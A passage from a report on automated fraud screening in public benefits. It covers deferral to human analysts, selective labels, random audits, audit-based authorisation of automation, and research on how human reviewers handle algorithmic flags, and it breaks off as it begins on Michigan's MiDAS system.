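The cost rule assumes that every analyst is equally good at every kind of case. Deferral methods, in which software hands a case to a person instead of deciding it, can work without that assumption.

The simplest method, rejection learning, dates to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. The software defers the cases with its least certain predictions to an analyst. But the analyst may do no better on those cases. If the software cannot read a blurred payslip, for example, the analyst may not be able to either.

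Learning to defer compares the software with the people who might take the case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rule for a team of analysts. If all mistakes are equally serious, the software keeps a case when it is more likely to be right than any of the analysts, and otherwise passes it to the analyst most likely to be right.

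Suppose the software is 70% likely to be right about a self-employed claimant's income, Anna 65% and Ben 85%. Ben should get the case. On another claim, the software is 55% likely to be right, but Anna and Ben are each no more than 50% likely to be right, so the software should decide it. Rejection learning would have deferred the second claim before the first.

This rule would give Ben too many cases if he were the best analyst for most of them. Alves and colleagues therefore limit each analyst's workload. They also assign different costs to missed fraud and false alarms. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right. A program then assigns the whole batch of cases to minimize the total cost.

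Their method needs only one analyst's verdict on each past case, which is what most agencies have. They also train the fraud model on every case, including the kinds that usually go to people. Some other methods let the model specialise in the cases it will decide, which makes it weak on the rest. This is a problem when half the team is ill and software has to decide those cases too.

In tests on fraud data with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. The tests used simulated analysts because hardly any public data records the decisions of many named or numbered analysts on the same kind of case.

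*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) had already provided a dataset for this purpose. It contains the decisions of 50 simulated analysts on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. The researchers produced each decision by reversing the true answer with a probability that depended on the application and, for many analysts, on the software's score. Some analysts were more likely to wrongly reject older customers, and some relied heavily on the score.

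The researchers limited each analyst's workload and compared several ways of assigning cases. With the software alone, the penalty for mistakes was 918 on their scale. Plain rejection learning declined the highest-scoring 5% of applications, gave the next group to analysts at random and accepted the rest. With a mixed team, this reduced the penalty to between 746 and 768. Two methods designed to match cases to analysts' strengths did slightly worse, at 765 to 790.

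Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate how often each analyst would miss one. A public agency could easily have the same problem. Matching cases to analysts by skill did help when everyone on the team had simpler patterns of error, so it may be worth trying where analysts have clear specialisms.

Plain rejection learning also gained less from analysts who relied on the software's score. The cost was about 815 with a team made up entirely of such analysts, compared with about 740 for a standard team of similar accuracy, presumably because the score-reliant analysts repeated many of the software's mistakes.

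FiFAR also shows how a technical setting can hide a judgement about harm. The researchers chose a threshold that would wrongly decline 5% of honest applicants, and used it to work out how much weight to give each kind of mistake. As a result, a missed fraud counts about 19 times as much as a wrongly declined applicant, compared with 1.5 times in the invented example above. An agency that copied the threshold would also adopt this weighting.

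The researchers warn that simulated analysts cannot replace real ones in a working system. To use learning to defer, an agency would also have to know when its own analysts had been right. It would need people who did not know the first result to review some of the analysts' decisions, because treating every decision as correct would give every analyst a perfect record.

### Why the probabilities may be wrong

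Suppose two regions each produce 1,000 claims, and 10% of the claims in each are fraudulent. The agency has investigated 90% of the claims in the north and 10% of those in the south, chosen at random within each region. It has found 90 frauds in the north and 10 in the south.

If developers label every uninvestigated claim as honest, the software will estimate a fraud rate of 9% in the north and 1% in the south. Under the cost rule, it will send northern claims to review and clear southern ones. Analysts will then find more fraud in the north, so the new data will seem to confirm the estimate, and the selective labels can preserve an old bias.

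Using only the investigated claims would solve the problem here, because the agency chose them at random. In practice, investigators usually pick claims that look suspicious, so the fraud rate among those claims is too high to use as an estimate for the rest.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem at online businesses such as Booking.com, the authors' employer. When software blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. Some companies therefore always approve a fixed percentage of payments, called a control group, and wait to see which ones prove fraudulent. This gives them unbiased data but lets some fraud through.

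A control group works for card payments because cardholders and card issuers report fraud. When someone lies on a benefit claim, there is usually no individual victim to report it. Paying the claim doesn't show whether it was fraudulent, so the agency has to review it to find out.

Outcomes also arrive late. Tax et al. report that an investigation can take minutes or days, and that an outside report of fraud can take days or weeks to arrive. Benefit cases can take longer if the claimant appeals. Until the outcomes are known, the newest claims are either missing from the data or recorded as honest.

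By the time the outcomes arrive, incoming claims may have changed. Fraudsters whose attempts fail try something else. Honest people change their behaviour too, as many did during the pandemic. A change to an earlier screen can also affect a later one. If new bank checks catch most claimants with undeclared savings, a later model that relied on signs of such savings will receive a different mix of claims.

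Developers can calibrate a model, which means adjusting its scores so that, for example, about 10% of the claims with a score of 10% are fraudulent. But they have to use past cases, so the scores can become inaccurate when fraudsters change their methods.

Underestimating the probability of fraud can be expensive. Suppose the software gives each of 10,000 claims a 3% probability of fraud and closes them, but 10% are fraudulent. Closing a claim without review costs £300 on average, while a review costs £210, so the agency loses £900,000 by not reviewing them. It will not notice the loss, because nobody looks at those claims.

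### What random audits cost

A random audit would reveal the mistake. The IRS has long used such audits. It has selected about 15,000 tax returns a year at random within groups and examined them almost line by line, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). The agency uses the results to estimate how much tax people underreport and to train one of the models used to choose returns for ordinary audits.

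The researchers, some of whom worked at the IRS, used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to compare ways of choosing 600 returns a year. Each year's audit results became available only a year later, as they usually do in practice.

| How the returns were chosen | Underreported tax found | Bias in the estimate of average underreporting | Spread of that estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
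| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest amount, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| At random, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Auditing taxpayers purely at random found less than a third as much money as auditing those with the highest predicted amounts, and more than half of the random audits found almost nothing. Those audits also took up the time of taxpayers who had done nothing wrong. But the most profitable method gave a badly biased picture of taxpayers as a whole.

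The method in the last row gives riskier returns a better chance of selection and corrects for this in the estimate, where a return that had a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. This removes the bias at little cost in revenue, but a few heavily weighted returns can make the estimate for any one year unreliable. Henderson and colleagues could reduce the spread to 24.5% by giving up another $1 million.

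Random audits may also discourage fraud, an effect the cost rule leaves out because it treats p as fixed. *Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024) models an administrator who weighs the cost of audits against the overpayments they deter. Under a fixed threshold, anyone who learns how to stay below 6.4% faces no risk of detection. Random audits add some risk, though perhaps not much. Only a penalty of £57,000 or more would financially deter someone who stands to gain £3,000 and faces a 5% chance of detection.

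### How many clean audits are enough

Suppose an agency wants to show that fewer than 1% of the claims its software closes are fraudulent. It draws 299 closed claims at random, and analysts find no fraud. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%. The agency can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%.

At 20 minutes each, 299 audits would take about 100 hours. Each audit of the Dutch police's advice not to file a complaint would take much longer, because analysts would have to contact sellers and couriers. At two hours each, 299 audits would take more than a third of an analyst's working year.

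If the sample contains a single fraud, 299 audits are not enough. An agency that wants to allow for one fraud has to plan 473 audits from the start. Even good software can fail the 299-audit test. If 0.5% of closed claims are fraudulent, there is only a 22% chance that all 299 audits will be clean.

The calculation also assumes that analysts detect every fraud they audit. If they detect 80%, as in the cost example, the agency needs 373 clean audits to support the same limit.

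A limit of 1% may be stricter than necessary. In the cost example, clearing a claim is cheaper than reviewing it if the probability of fraud is below 6.4%, and 46 clean audits would show that the average is below that. But some groups of claims may have a fraud rate much higher than the average. A sample of 299 might include only 15 claims from a group that makes up 5% of the total, and 15 clean audits rule out only fraud rates above about 18%.

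The audits describe the sampled claims, so they support closing today's claims only if nothing important has changed since the sample was taken.

### A framework for authorising automation

In an August 2026 preprint, *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng develops a full procedure for this problem. Deng tested it on financial data with simulated audits, in which a program revealed the known answer for randomly chosen transactions after a delay. No analyst took part, so the audits never missed a fraud.

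Deng first proves that no amount of past evidence can guarantee that automated decisions are safe today. Suppose an agency has audited claims up to March and wants to close July's claims automatically. It has seen July's claims and their scores, but does not know which are fraudulent. Its records would be the same whether every claim it is about to close is honest or every one is fraudulent, so any procedure that uses only those records must make the same decision in both cases and will be wrong every time in one of them.

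An agency would not expect every claim to become fraudulent between March and July, but that is an assumption about how fast fraud can change, and the audits cannot prove it. Deng makes the agency quantify this assumption by stating the most that the error rate could have risen per day or month since the audits. The agency has to choose this allowance before it sees the audit results.

The procedure then has seven steps, which the agency repeats in each period:

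1. Select cases for audit at random, at a constant rate.
2. Use only the audit results that have already arrived.
3. For each possible threshold, count the audits and the errors, and calculate the average age of the evidence.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the past error rate and add the allowance for change. Approve the threshold only if the total is within the agency's error limit.
5. Choose the approved thresholds that let software clear and block the most cases. If none passes for one of these actions, switch that action off.
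6. If the two ranges overlap, keep automatic clearing and switch off automatic blocking.
7. Send all other cases to people, and count the audits of automated cases as part of their workload.

In one example, the limit on the error rate was 2%. The software's 6,643 audit results included 85 errors, or 1.28%. The upper bound on the error rate was 1.906%, so automatic approval could go ahead if the agency made no allowance for change. Of that day's 3,267 payments, software approved 2,777 and people decided 490. People also audited 308 of the approved payments, for a total of 798, or 24.4% of the day's payments. The hidden answers later showed that 41 of the approved payments, or 1.48%, were fraudulent.

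This threshold passed only narrowly. The evidence was about 15 days old on average, so the threshold would have failed if the agency had allowed for a rise of even 0.01 percentage points a day.

Testing many thresholds requires more evidence, because one of them may pass by luck. With 40 possible thresholds for each action, Deng's correction raises the minimum number of clean audits for a 1% limit from 299 to 784 in the first period and 1,242 in the tenth.

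### How much the framework automated

The main results assume that error rates have not changed since the audits.

| Data | Error limit for approvals | Audit rate | Automated | Decided by people | Audits of automated cases | Total human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 15.6% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline, card payments | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 46.0% |
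| Elliptic++, bitcoin transactions | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 24.4% | 43.1% |

On the bitcoin data, software decided 81.3% of cases, but people still had to review 43.1%, and more than half of those reviews were audits. An agency that expected to save 81.3% of its review work would have far too few reviewers.

However, more auditing can reduce the total workload. In a related test on the online payments, people reviewed 27.0% of cases at an audit rate of 5% but only 23.2% at a rate of 10%, because the extra evidence allowed software to approve more payments. At a rate of 30%, the audits themselves raised the share of cases people reviewed to 37.6%.

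An average automation rate can also hide wide variation. On the card payments, the rate ranged from about 33% to 96% depending on which cases the random audits selected. In at least one period in twenty, people had to review everything.

For the online payments, allowing for a rise in the error rate of just 0.05 percentage points a day reduced automation from 84.4% to 5.4%. The high automation rates therefore depend heavily on the assumption that the error rate does not rise, which the audits cannot test.

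A further test used the synthetic bank applications on which FiFAR is based. Deng had specified in advance that, under the largest allowance for change, the framework should send every case to people. It failed the test because it still automated 99.2% of cases. Deng concludes that no single allowance suits every dataset.

The low fraud rate is a simpler explanation for much of the automation. Only 1.3% of the applications in the test period were fraudulent, and the error limit for cleared cases was 2%, so software could have approved every application and stayed within the limit. Such a limit is useful only if it is well below the fraud rate.

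Even then, the limit does not show how much of the fraud gets through. Of the online payments, 3.7% were fraudulent. Software approved 84.4% of all the payments, and about 1.4% of those it approved were fraudulent, so it approved roughly a third of all the fraud before audits caught some of it.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to control the share of mistakes that escape review. People check every decision in which the software's confidence is below a threshold, and a random sample of the rest. The threshold rises when a random check finds a mistake, and falls slightly when people find a mistake in a case below it.

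For example, suppose an agency wants to miss no more than 10% of fraudulent claims and checks 5% of the confident clearances at random. With a step size of 0.01, a fraud found in a random check raises the threshold by 0.17, while a fraud found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001. The first change is much larger because each fraud found in a random check represents about 20 that nobody checked.

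This method needs no assumption about how fast fraud changes. This is consistent with Deng's proof because Gibbs and colleagues guarantee an average over a long run of decisions, not the safety of today's decisions. The guarantee is also weak when fraud is rare. With 1,000 frauds in the example above, up to 22% could still escape. The method also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake and that the threshold can change before the next decision, but a benefit investigation may take months.

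### What carries over to public benefits

Deng's proof does not depend on the type of case, so it applies to benefits as much as to payments. An agency can also adopt the practice of counting audits and ordinary reviews against the same staff hours. The automation rates will not carry over, because they depend on the data, the error limits and how quickly outcomes arrive.

Delay is likely to be the greatest difficulty. Suppose a benefits agency sets a limit of 1% and assumes the rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month. If its audit results are six months old on average, it has to subtract 0.6 points from the limit and show that the past rate was below 0.4%. That takes 748 clean audits, compared with 299 if there were no delay. If the results are ten months old, no number of audits is enough.

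The agency must also decide what counts as an error. Deng's datasets label each transaction as fraudulent or legitimate, but an audit of a benefit claim may establish only that the amount was wrong. The agency could therefore set its limit on wrong awards of any kind, as long as it does not report the result as a fraud rate.

Automatic stops have much weaker support than automatic clearances. Deng's procedure authorised automatic stops only on the bitcoin data, not on either payment dataset. An agency could use the procedure for clearances alone and leave every stop to an analyst.

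Random audits would require some honest claimants to answer questions about claims that raised no suspicion. The agency can limit this burden by starting with records it already holds and continuing to pay claimants during the audit. It should not rely on those records alone, because they are probably the same ones the software used to clear the claim.

Deng's procedure returns cases to people when the evidence is too old or too weak. A bank with enough analysts might manage that for a day, but an agency with 100,000 claims and enough staff to review 6,000 could not. It would be under pressure to keep closing claims without adequate evidence. Before automating anything, the agency should decide which claims its analysts would take back first and what would happen to the rest.

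## How well people review flagged cases

The cost example used invented error rates for analysts. Real analysts' error rates depend on what they know, what they expect to find and how much time they have.

Suppose the woman with £17,000 in savings is holding £8,000 of it for her mother. She sends the agency a letter from her mother and an old bank statement showing the transfer. An analyst could still get her case wrong in several ways.

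He may accept the flag because a computer produced it, and disregard the letter. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Psychologists call acting on a wrong output an error of commission. Staff can also make an error of omission by missing a fraud because the software didn't flag it.

An analyst may also accept a flag because the claimant fits his idea of a benefit cheat, although he would have believed her letter if someone else had sent it. Researchers call this selective adherence. An analyst with this habit may reject many flags and look independent, but still fail to question flags on people he already suspects.

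Or he may doubt the flag but have ten minutes for the case, no access to the mother's bank records and a manager who has to approve every clearance. In that case his judgement is sound, and training would not help him. The file would look the same in all of these situations, with his signature under the software's finding.

### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested the first two failures in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. If people trusted machines more than experts, the first group should have followed the prediction more often, but the researchers found no evidence that it did.

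The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated this comparison and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

For the third study, the researchers recruited 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair exposed discrimination by public authorities. They found no automation bias and, this time, no selective adherence. They suggest the affair had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, or guessed which answer would look bad. If the researchers are right, the effect could fade as officials forget the affair or retire.

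The finding on automation bias is narrow because the test only compares how often people follow a machine's advice with how often they follow a person's. If 40% of participants in both groups had followed the wrong prediction, the result would still be "no automation bias", even though 40% would have treated a teacher unfairly. A wrong decision affects a claimant in much the same way whether the analyst followed software or a colleague.

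A single survey also cannot reproduce months of work with a system that is usually right. An analyst who has checked 200 flags and found 190 of them correct has good reason to look less carefully at the next one, and she will skim the wrong flags along with the rest.

### Advice that fits an officer's expectations

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) surveyed Dutch police officers for *‘Just like I thought’*. The Dutch police also built the web-shop checker. About 400 officers received the survey, and the final sample contained 124, who completed 294 scenarios in total.

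Each scenario described a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. The officer had to help close off the area and could go to one of two locations. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of the locations. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which location officers would expect. For example, officers had said that cash machine robbers almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so the location near the motorway was the expected one.

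The study randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected location and whether it gave a reason. The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Average trust in the recommendation (1 to 7) | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Location that officers did not expect | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Location that officers expected | 5.26 | 5.25 |

After allowing for officers who completed several scenarios, expected recommendations scored 0.38 points higher, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Explanations added 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance. Officers were also more likely to follow a recommendation they trusted.

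Selten and colleagues overstate their result when they write that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought". Even unexpected and unexplained recommendations scored above the midpoint of the trust scale. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer would follow the system by about 28%, so a difference of 0.38 points would raise the odds by about 10%. That would move an officer from a 50% chance of following the advice to about 52%. Expectations may also affect officers' choices without changing their trust ratings, so the full effect could be larger.

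The scenarios also had no correct answer, so although they show that officers prefer advice they expect, they can't show whether officers notice mistakes. Selten and colleagues recognise that this preference can help or harm. It will lead officers with sound instincts to resist a faulty system, but it will also lead prejudiced officers to resist a fair one.

The result on explanations may matter most for fraud analysts, because agencies often offer explanations as the main protection against blind trust. An analyst who believes that shops with foreign bank accounts are usually fake may accept such a flag without an explanation, and a good explanation may not persuade her to doubt a shop she considers honest. The checks that the web-shop checker suggests, such as a test payment, could be more useful because they can give her new facts.

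Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, 2025) take a similar view of police work. They want explanations to help officers decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation, and they propose a model of the personal, task and organisational factors that affect this choice. Agencies would still have to test the model on real decisions.

### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

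Call screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, noticed many of the mistakes made by a risk-scoring tool. The screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate, and the tool gives them a risk score for each report. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and showed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores, so they could check whether screeners' decisions had followed the displayed scores or the correct ones.

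Screeners made different decisions after they got the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They were particularly good at identifying families whose scores were too low. Among screened-in families whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher, social workers opened a case for more than half.

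| Outcome of investigated reports | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Social worker opened a case | 18% | 21% |
| Family already had an open case | 19% | 23% |
| No case | 63% | 56% |

The share of visits to families who had or received a case therefore rose from 37% to 44%, despite the wrong scores. Other things may have changed at the same time, so the increase cannot be attributed entirely to the tool and the screeners. Nobody visited the families whom screeners turned away, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

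*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes much of the success to the screeners' autonomy and their access to the county's records. When the tool had miscounted a family's earlier contact with child welfare, screeners could look up the correct history, and they also knew what the caller had said. A fraud analyst who receives only a name, an account number and a balance above £16,000 is in a much weaker position to catch such errors.

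The clearest evidence from the hotline concerns scores that were too low. The equivalent in fraud work would be an analyst who finds fraud in a claim that the software scored as low-risk. Clearing an honest person with a high score may take more courage, because the analyst's name is on the decision if the claim later proves fraudulent, whereas an honest claimant who loses money may never complain.

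### Tax inspectors and an algorithm in Senegal

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test using real tax audits in Senegal. Tax inspectors selected half of the annual audit programme, and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half. The inspectors chose their cases without seeing the algorithm's choices, according to the trial's registered design (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2019).

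The inspectors selected cases better than the algorithm did. They were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit that the algorithm had selected, and the algorithm's cases led to 47% less detected evasion. The algorithm's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. A machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, so the simple scoring method does not explain the whole difference.

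The size of the inspectors' lead varies widely between versions of the research. An interim summary by Brockmeyer reported similar amounts of detected evasion in the two groups, and found that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. Another abstract of the 2025 paper put the shortfall at 89%. The 47% figure also appears in the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026), whose results a World Bank team reproduced. It is probably the best available estimate, but an agency should not plan its staffing around it.

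Inspectors also affected the result by skipping more of the algorithm's cases. If they completed 80% of the audits on their own list and 63% of those on the algorithm's, and every completed audit found the same amount, the algorithm's list would produce 21% less. According to Brockmeyer's summary, the observable characteristics of the cases cannot explain why inspectors skipped more of the algorithm's. The inspectors may have known that some firms were not worth a visit, or they may have preferred cases they had chosen themselves.

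The researchers think the overall result reflects the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data, which included tax returns, customs records and government payments to firms. An inspector may know that a restaurant with few declared sales is full every evening, which none of those records would show.

Software may do better when it replaces only people's weakest choices. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used past Italian tax records on sole proprietors to estimate that replacing the 10% least promising audits with ones chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. The estimate depends on how well the researchers corrected for people having chosen the audits in those records. It also assumes that inspectors would pursue the algorithm's cases as thoroughly as their own, which Senegal's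 inspectors may not have done.

### When officials know less than the software

In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) found the opposite for a different tax task in Senegal, valuing property. Fixed rules produced better valuations than either officials or methods that combined rules with officials' discretion.

The researchers attribute the difference to officials' limited knowledge rather than collusion with owners. In a test described by the World Bank, officials estimated an expensive property's rental value from a picture. They had nothing to gain by guessing low, but on average their estimates put a property from the top fifth of the market in the middle fifth. In real work, such mistakes would let the owners of the most expensive homes pay too little tax. Officials' discretion might still help in a part of the market where the models lacked important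 information.

The findings of the two Senegalese studies are compatible. Rental value depends largely on features that an official can record and a formula can combine, whereas tax evasion depends on what a firm has left out of its records. An inspector with local knowledge may be better at spotting those omissions than an algorithm that uses only what firms and third parties report.

Much of the earlier research examined whether people follow a machine too readily. The recent Senegalese studies suggest that agencies should also ask what the reviewer knows that the machine does not. An official who has no extra information but confidently overrides the software will make its decisions worse.

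### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair screen

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a tool to help staff decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city wanted to prevent fraud while protecting applicants' rights, and spent a great deal of time and money following recommended practice. MIT Technology Review (2025) investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

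Early tests of Smart Check showed biased results, and the city revised the algorithm before trying it on live applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the project summary published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city found the tool neither fair nor effective enough and abandoned it. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry gives September 2023 as the end date.

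Staff investigated the people Smart Check flagged, so they could in principle clear anyone flagged by mistake. But even perfect investigators could not have removed the bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool flags 80 of 1,000 honest men and 120 of 1,000 honest women, and investigators correctly clear all 200. The women still face 50% more investigations, which may involve home visits, requests for documents and delays.

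An agency therefore has to measure bias in whom its software selects as well as in its final decisions. Tests on past cases may not be enough. Amsterdam discovered this when a live pilot revealed the problem before Smart Check went into routine use.

### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that requiring human review can do harm. Many of the policies let governments use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it or controls the final decision. This condition protects people only if the overseer can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes, and Green argues that the evidence suggests people generally cannot.

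If he is right, the policies do more harm than good, because they make a faulty tool seem acceptable, so legislators and the public examine it less closely. They also let the agency and the company that sold the tool shift responsibility to the person who signed the decision.

The screening example, with 5,850 flagged claims of which 4,950 are honest, shows how this could happen. A critic asks why the agency uses software that flags so many honest people, and the agency answers that an analyst reviews every flag. That answer is true whether the analysts clear 95% of the honest claims and wrongly stop about 250, or clear half and wrongly stop 2,475. The discussion may end there, before anyone asks what share of honest claims the analysts clear.

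Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications before the agency could adopt the tool.

The child-welfare hotline is the best counterexample to Green's pessimism about reviewers. Screeners there caught many wrong scores because they had their own evidence and some authority to act on it, which shows that people can oversee an algorithm in at least some workplaces. Selten and colleagues also argue that officials should keep the discretion to overrule faulty recommendations.

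But the reply applies only where reviewers have independent evidence, time and authority, and a rule that merely requires a human decision does not provide any of these. The property valuations in Senegal show that the reviewer's evidence must also be good. Green's demand for proof still holds, because an agency would have to show that its own analysts work under conditions closer to those at the hotline.

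### How strong the analyst's own evidence must be

The cost rule can give a rough idea of what counts as useful independent evidence. With the costs used earlier, an analyst who must clear or stop a claim should clear it if the probability of fraud is below 40%. Suppose 60% of flags of a certain kind are correct.

Before she looks at anything else, the odds of fraud are 60 to 40, or 1.5. They have to fall below 40 to 60, or 0.67. Her new evidence must therefore be more than 2.25 times as likely to come from an honest claimant as from a fraudster. A bank statement that traces the £8,000 to the mother could easily meet this standard. A polite letter without documents might not, because a fraudster could write one too.

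If the analyst sees only the data the software used, she usually has no reason to change the odds. She can still notice data the software misinterpreted, such as a joint account it treated as the claimant's own. Otherwise, her review adds only her general impression of the case, which stereotypes can influence.

The analyst needs time to obtain evidence. If the mother's bank takes a week to send the statement and the analyst has to close the case today, she can't use it. She also needs authority, because even with convincing evidence she may be unable to release the payment without approval from a manager who has never read the file.

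### Possible remedies

An agency could ask analysts to record a first judgement before they see the software's score, so that the score doesn't influence how they read the file. This works poorly if every file in the queue comes from the software, because analysts then know that each case was flagged. The agency could mix in cases from its random audit so that analysts have to judge each file without knowing whether it was flagged.

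The experiments above don't show whether this would improve decisions. Selten's results suggest that an analyst who has written down that a claimant looks dishonest may then defend that opinion against a low score. The record would at least show how often analysts change their minds and in which direction. Since the method takes extra time, an agency could begin with cases where intent is at issue or a mistake would be hard to undo.

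Planted test cases give more direct evidence, because the agency already knows the correct answer. It could take an old claim that software wrongly flagged and an appeal later cleared, change the names, and put it in the queue. Suppose analysts review 50 such files and wrongly uphold the flag in 10. Their estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 34%. At 20 minutes a file, the test takes about 17 hours. A team can spare that much time, but 50 files are far too few to rank its members.

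Test cases can also separate the three failures. The agency could look for selective adherence by giving similar analysts the same file under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds, much as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did with teachers. It could look for automation bias by showing the score to only half of the analysts, and it could check whether time is the problem by comparing results from quiet and busy weeks. The tests will probably make analysts look better than they are, because cases with a known answer tend to be clearer. Analysts who recognise a planted file may also take more care with it.

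Many offices could change the paperwork more cheaply. If an analyst has to write a justification only when she disagrees with the software, agreeing is quicker, and she will notice this if she has a daily target. For example, if she reviews 24 claims in an eight-hour day and each override takes ten extra minutes, overriding ten flags adds 100 minutes, enough time for five more reviews.

Requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree with a flag, as well as when they disagree, would remove this incentive. The reason should name a piece of evidence other than the flag, since "the score was high" shows only that the reviewer read the score. The hotline screeners overrode wrong scores even when they needed approval, so extra steps do not always prevent disagreement. But their results do not show how many more mistakes they would have corrected if they had not needed approval. Compulsory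 reasons could also become stock phrases within weeks, and a supervisor would have to read a sample to check whether this had happened.

Workload limits address the third failure most directly. Two people with 100,000 complaints, like the staff of the Small Business Administration's hotline, cannot investigate each one, however carefully they think. A limit should cover the whole task, including waiting for documents and calling third parties, because an average of 20 minutes may include simple cases that take five minutes and difficult ones that take three hours. But if the agency halves each analyst's caseload without hiring anyone, half of the flagged people will wait longer or go unreviewed.

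More time will not help an analyst who has already checked all the available records. An agency with a little money to spend might gain more from giving its analysts access to another set of records than from giving them ten more minutes with the same file. The hotline findings offer some support for this, although the researchers did not compare the two options.

### Why the override rate is not enough

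An agency could publish how often its analysts reject a flag. A rate near zero is a reason for concern, particularly if the software has low precision. In the screening example, about 85% of flags fell on honest claims, so analysts who made no mistakes would reject about 85% of flags. If fraud were ten times rarer, they would reject 98%. An agency that reported a 20% rejection rate in that case would be stopping thousands of honest claims, though the rate might suggest that its analysts were reviewing flags carefully.

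With more precise software, 20% could be exactly right. The rate depends on the quality of both the software and the analysts. Let π be the precision of the flags, and let d and f again be the shares of frauds that analysts detect and of honest claims that they wrongly stop. Then:

override rate = π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)

The first part counts frauds that analysts wrongly clear, and the second counts honest people they correctly clear. Very different values of d and f can give the same total. The table compares two invented offices, each with 1,000 flagged cases, 400 of them fraudulent.

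| Result of 1,000 reviews | Careful office | Office that tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people cleared | 480 | 300 |
| Honest people wrongly stopped | 120 | 300 |
| Frauds detected | 380 | 200 |
| Frauds wrongly cleared | 20 | 200 |
| Override rate | 50% | 50% |

Changes in the override rate over time are just as hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 50% to 30%, the software may have improved, the analysts may have become tired, or a manager may have complained about delays. Setting a target would make the rate even less useful, because analysts could meet it by rejecting flags at random.

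The overall override rate can also hide selective adherence. Suppose each of two ethnic groups has 500 flags, 300 of them on honest people, and analysts detect every fraud. They clear 270 honest people in one group and 150 in the other. The published override rate of 42% doesn't show that flagged honest people in the second group are five times as likely to have their payments stopped.

To make the rate informative, an agency would have to recheck random samples of both the flags its analysts upheld and those they overrode. The second reviewer should not see the software's score or the first analyst's decision. The agency could then publish estimates of how often analysts wrongly uphold flags and how often they wrongly override them, broken down by group where the samples are large enough.

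## What went wrong when flags or filters replaced investigation

An agency that does not recheck its decisions usually learns about its mistakes from the people they harmed. In Michigan, Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, agencies demanded money or stopped payments because of flags that nobody had properly investigated. British and German agencies have made the opposite mistake, leaving reports of possible crime unread.

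### Michigan: fraud findings without review

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had drawn benefits while earning. People claim unemployment benefits by the week, but MiDAS checked their claims against income for a whole quarter. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explains that the software averaged the quarter's income and "spread" it over every week.

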